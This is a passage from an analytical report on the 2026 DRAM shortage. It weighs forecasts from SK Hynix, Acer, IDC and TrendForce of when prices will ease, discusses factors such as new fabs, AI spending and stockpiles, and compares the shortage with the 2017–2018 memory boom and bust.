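SK Hynix also has a lot to gain from the forecast. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company had record revenue of $78.3 billion in the third quarter. Customers who expect four more years of shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at today's prices, and *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that by late October the company had such agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Because customers are committing money, the agreements are some evidence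 that they share the company's view. But a seller certain that prices would stay high until 2030 would have less reason to commit its output in advance, so SK Hynix may partly be insuring itself against a downturn it describes as unlikely.

Acer is more optimistic about PC prices, forecasting that they could peak in mid-2027 and ease somewhat later that year. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast of a peak a year later. Acer buys memory and sells PCs, so it would like chip makers to believe that their prices can't last and investors to believe that sales will recover. But it could still be right about its own prices even if memory stays short, because PC prices can fall if memory prices merely stop rising and processors become cheaper, or if PC makers with too much stock start a price war.

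Schenker's forecast that supplies will stay tight through 2027 and beyond has no end date, so it is compatible with nearly all the others.

The research firms don't make or buy chips, but they sell their analysis to companies that do, and their record on this shortage is poor. IDC has twice pushed back its expected date of relief. In June it saw no meaningful relief before the end of 2027, in July it expected the shortage to ease in early 2028, and in December it named the second half of 2028. TrendForce greatly underestimated the first price jumps. Both firms underestimated the shortage, which is a reason to take the later dates seriously. But forecasters who keep raising their estimates to match recent prices can easily miss when prices start to fall.

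TrendForce's and Counterpoint's forecasts for the first half of 2027 are the most useful for someone buying a laptop soon, because chip makers have already committed much of that supply. The evidence doesn't support much confidence about 2029 or 2030, because the outcome depends on how many data centres cloud companies build and how many fabs chip makers finish, and neither group has settled its plans that far ahead.

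### What could end it sooner

New factories are the surest way to end the shortage, but they won't end it quickly. IDC expects Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Chinese makers such as CXMT to expand in 2028, bringing some relief in the second half of the year. It expects PC shipments to grow by only 4% that year, to about 236 million, far below the 296 million implied for 2025. Much of the new output will go to AI and server customers, who pay more.

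Some announced plants won't increase the supply of chips. SK Hynix has started building a factory in Indiana that will package and test HBM made from South Korean wafers. Hardware Compass reports that the factory's cleanroom should start operating in the second half of 2028 and mass production in the third quarter of 2029, without adding wafer capacity. The factory therefore won't produce more DRAM for laptops, though it may help SK Hynix deliver HBM to American customers.

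Chip makers cut investment after the pandemic boom collapsed, which made the shortage worse. ICTbusiness' *Memory Costs Will Reduce PC and Smartphone Shipments in 2026* attributes a supply gap in the low-power memory used in phones to these cuts and to the move to AI products. Thin laptops use related chips. Chip makers remember the last glut, which is one reason to expect them to expand cautiously even at record prices.

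Chinese makers have more reason to expand quickly because they want a larger market share. EconoTimes reported in November that most of the capacity planned in China should become available within two years and could lower DRAM contract prices. CXMT had about 9% of DRAM revenue. If its share of output is similar and it increases production by 50%, world supply would grow by about 4.5%, more than twice the amount freed by the fall in PC sales. This wouldn't close KB's gap by itself, but if US cloud companies refuse to buy chips from a new supplier, the extra supply could help PC makers more than a 4.5% increase otherwise would.

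Lower AI spending would ease the shortage faster than any new factory. HBM and server modules take 51% of all DRAM bits. If their buyers needed a fifth less, that would free about 10% of the world's output, roughly the shortfall KB expected. Not all servers are for AI, so AI companies would have to cut their purchases by more than a fifth, but that is still a much smaller change than the rise in their spending over the previous two years.

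In its December forecast, IDC nevertheless doubts that weaker AI demand would quickly help PC buyers (新浪科技; Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). One likely reason is that cloud companies can't simply stop buying chips they have already committed to buy. According to Gangwar, long-term agreements and AI orders cover about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. PC and phone makers would also buy some of the freed memory for customers who had postponed their purchases.

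Jim Handy, who thought memory prices could return to their 2024 levels if cloud companies cut back, has the stronger case on prices. Chip makers would enforce a contract only as long as doing so was worth more to them than keeping the customer happy, and customers with too much memory could resell it. Buyers who expected lower prices would also postpone orders, so the spot price would fall within weeks, before the extra chips arrived. IDC may still be right about PC sales, because the cheaper memory would take months to reach shops and a collapse in AI spending could damage the wider economy.

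Stockpiles would make a turn from shortage to surplus sharper. TechSpot reports that some data-centre operators are securing memory and other chips before they have the power or buildings to use them. If server customers used up four extra weeks of memory in one quarter, total DRAM demand that quarter would fall by about 13%, enough to turn the shortage into a small surplus. PC makers and module makers would have the same reason to run down their stocks, and duplicate orders would disappear.

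This relief would be temporary if servers kept using as much memory as before. Customers would use up their stocks in a quarter or two and have to buy at the full rate again. If prices fell only because of destocking, it would be a good time to buy a laptop, but it wouldn't mean that the shortage had ended.

### The memory boom of 2017–2018

Cloud companies also drove much of the previous big memory boom. From mid-2016, DRAM contract prices rose for nine quarters in a row, to roughly two and a half times their starting level, as companies filled new data centres and phones gained more memory. PC buyers were much less affected than in 2026. According to IDC's figures at the time, makers shipped about 260 million PCs in both 2017 and 2018.

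The boom ended within a few months. In late 2018 the cloud companies found they had bought more memory than they needed and began using up their stocks, just as chip makers were bringing new capacity into production. The contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from about $8.20 in September 2018 to about $2.90 in July 2019. Operating profit at Samsung's chip business fell from about 45 trillion won in 2018 to 14 trillion in 2019. Before the slump, memory makers had argued that data centres made their business less cyclical, much as Kwak did in August 2026.

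| | 2016–2018 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in DRAM contract prices | about 2.5 times in nine quarters | about 6.8 times in six quarters |
| Highest price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip | about $8.20 | $27.50 (October 2026) |
| PC shipments | almost unchanged | down 13.9% in 2026 (forecast) |
| What happened next | prices fell by almost two thirds in ten months | further rises forecast for 2027 |

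The two chip prices slightly overstate the difference, because DDR4 was the main type of PC memory in 2018 and the largest makers are now phasing it out. But the earlier episode shows how quickly prices can fall when data-centre customers stop adding to their stocks, even if the number of servers they run doesn't collapse.

There are also reasons to expect memory prices to fall more slowly this time. Chip makers have sold far more of their future output under long contracts, often with prepayments, and HBM now takes up wafers that were available for ordinary memory in 2018. Chip makers also entered talks on 2027 contracts with very low stocks, and a glut requires surplus chips somewhere in the supply chain. If large stocks exist, cloud companies are the most likely to hold them, as they were in 2018.

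Even a slump as deep as the last one wouldn't bring prices back to their mid-2025 level. If DRAM contract prices fell by almost two thirds from their fourth-quarter 2026 level, the $339 module would cost about $120, more than twice its mid-2025 price.
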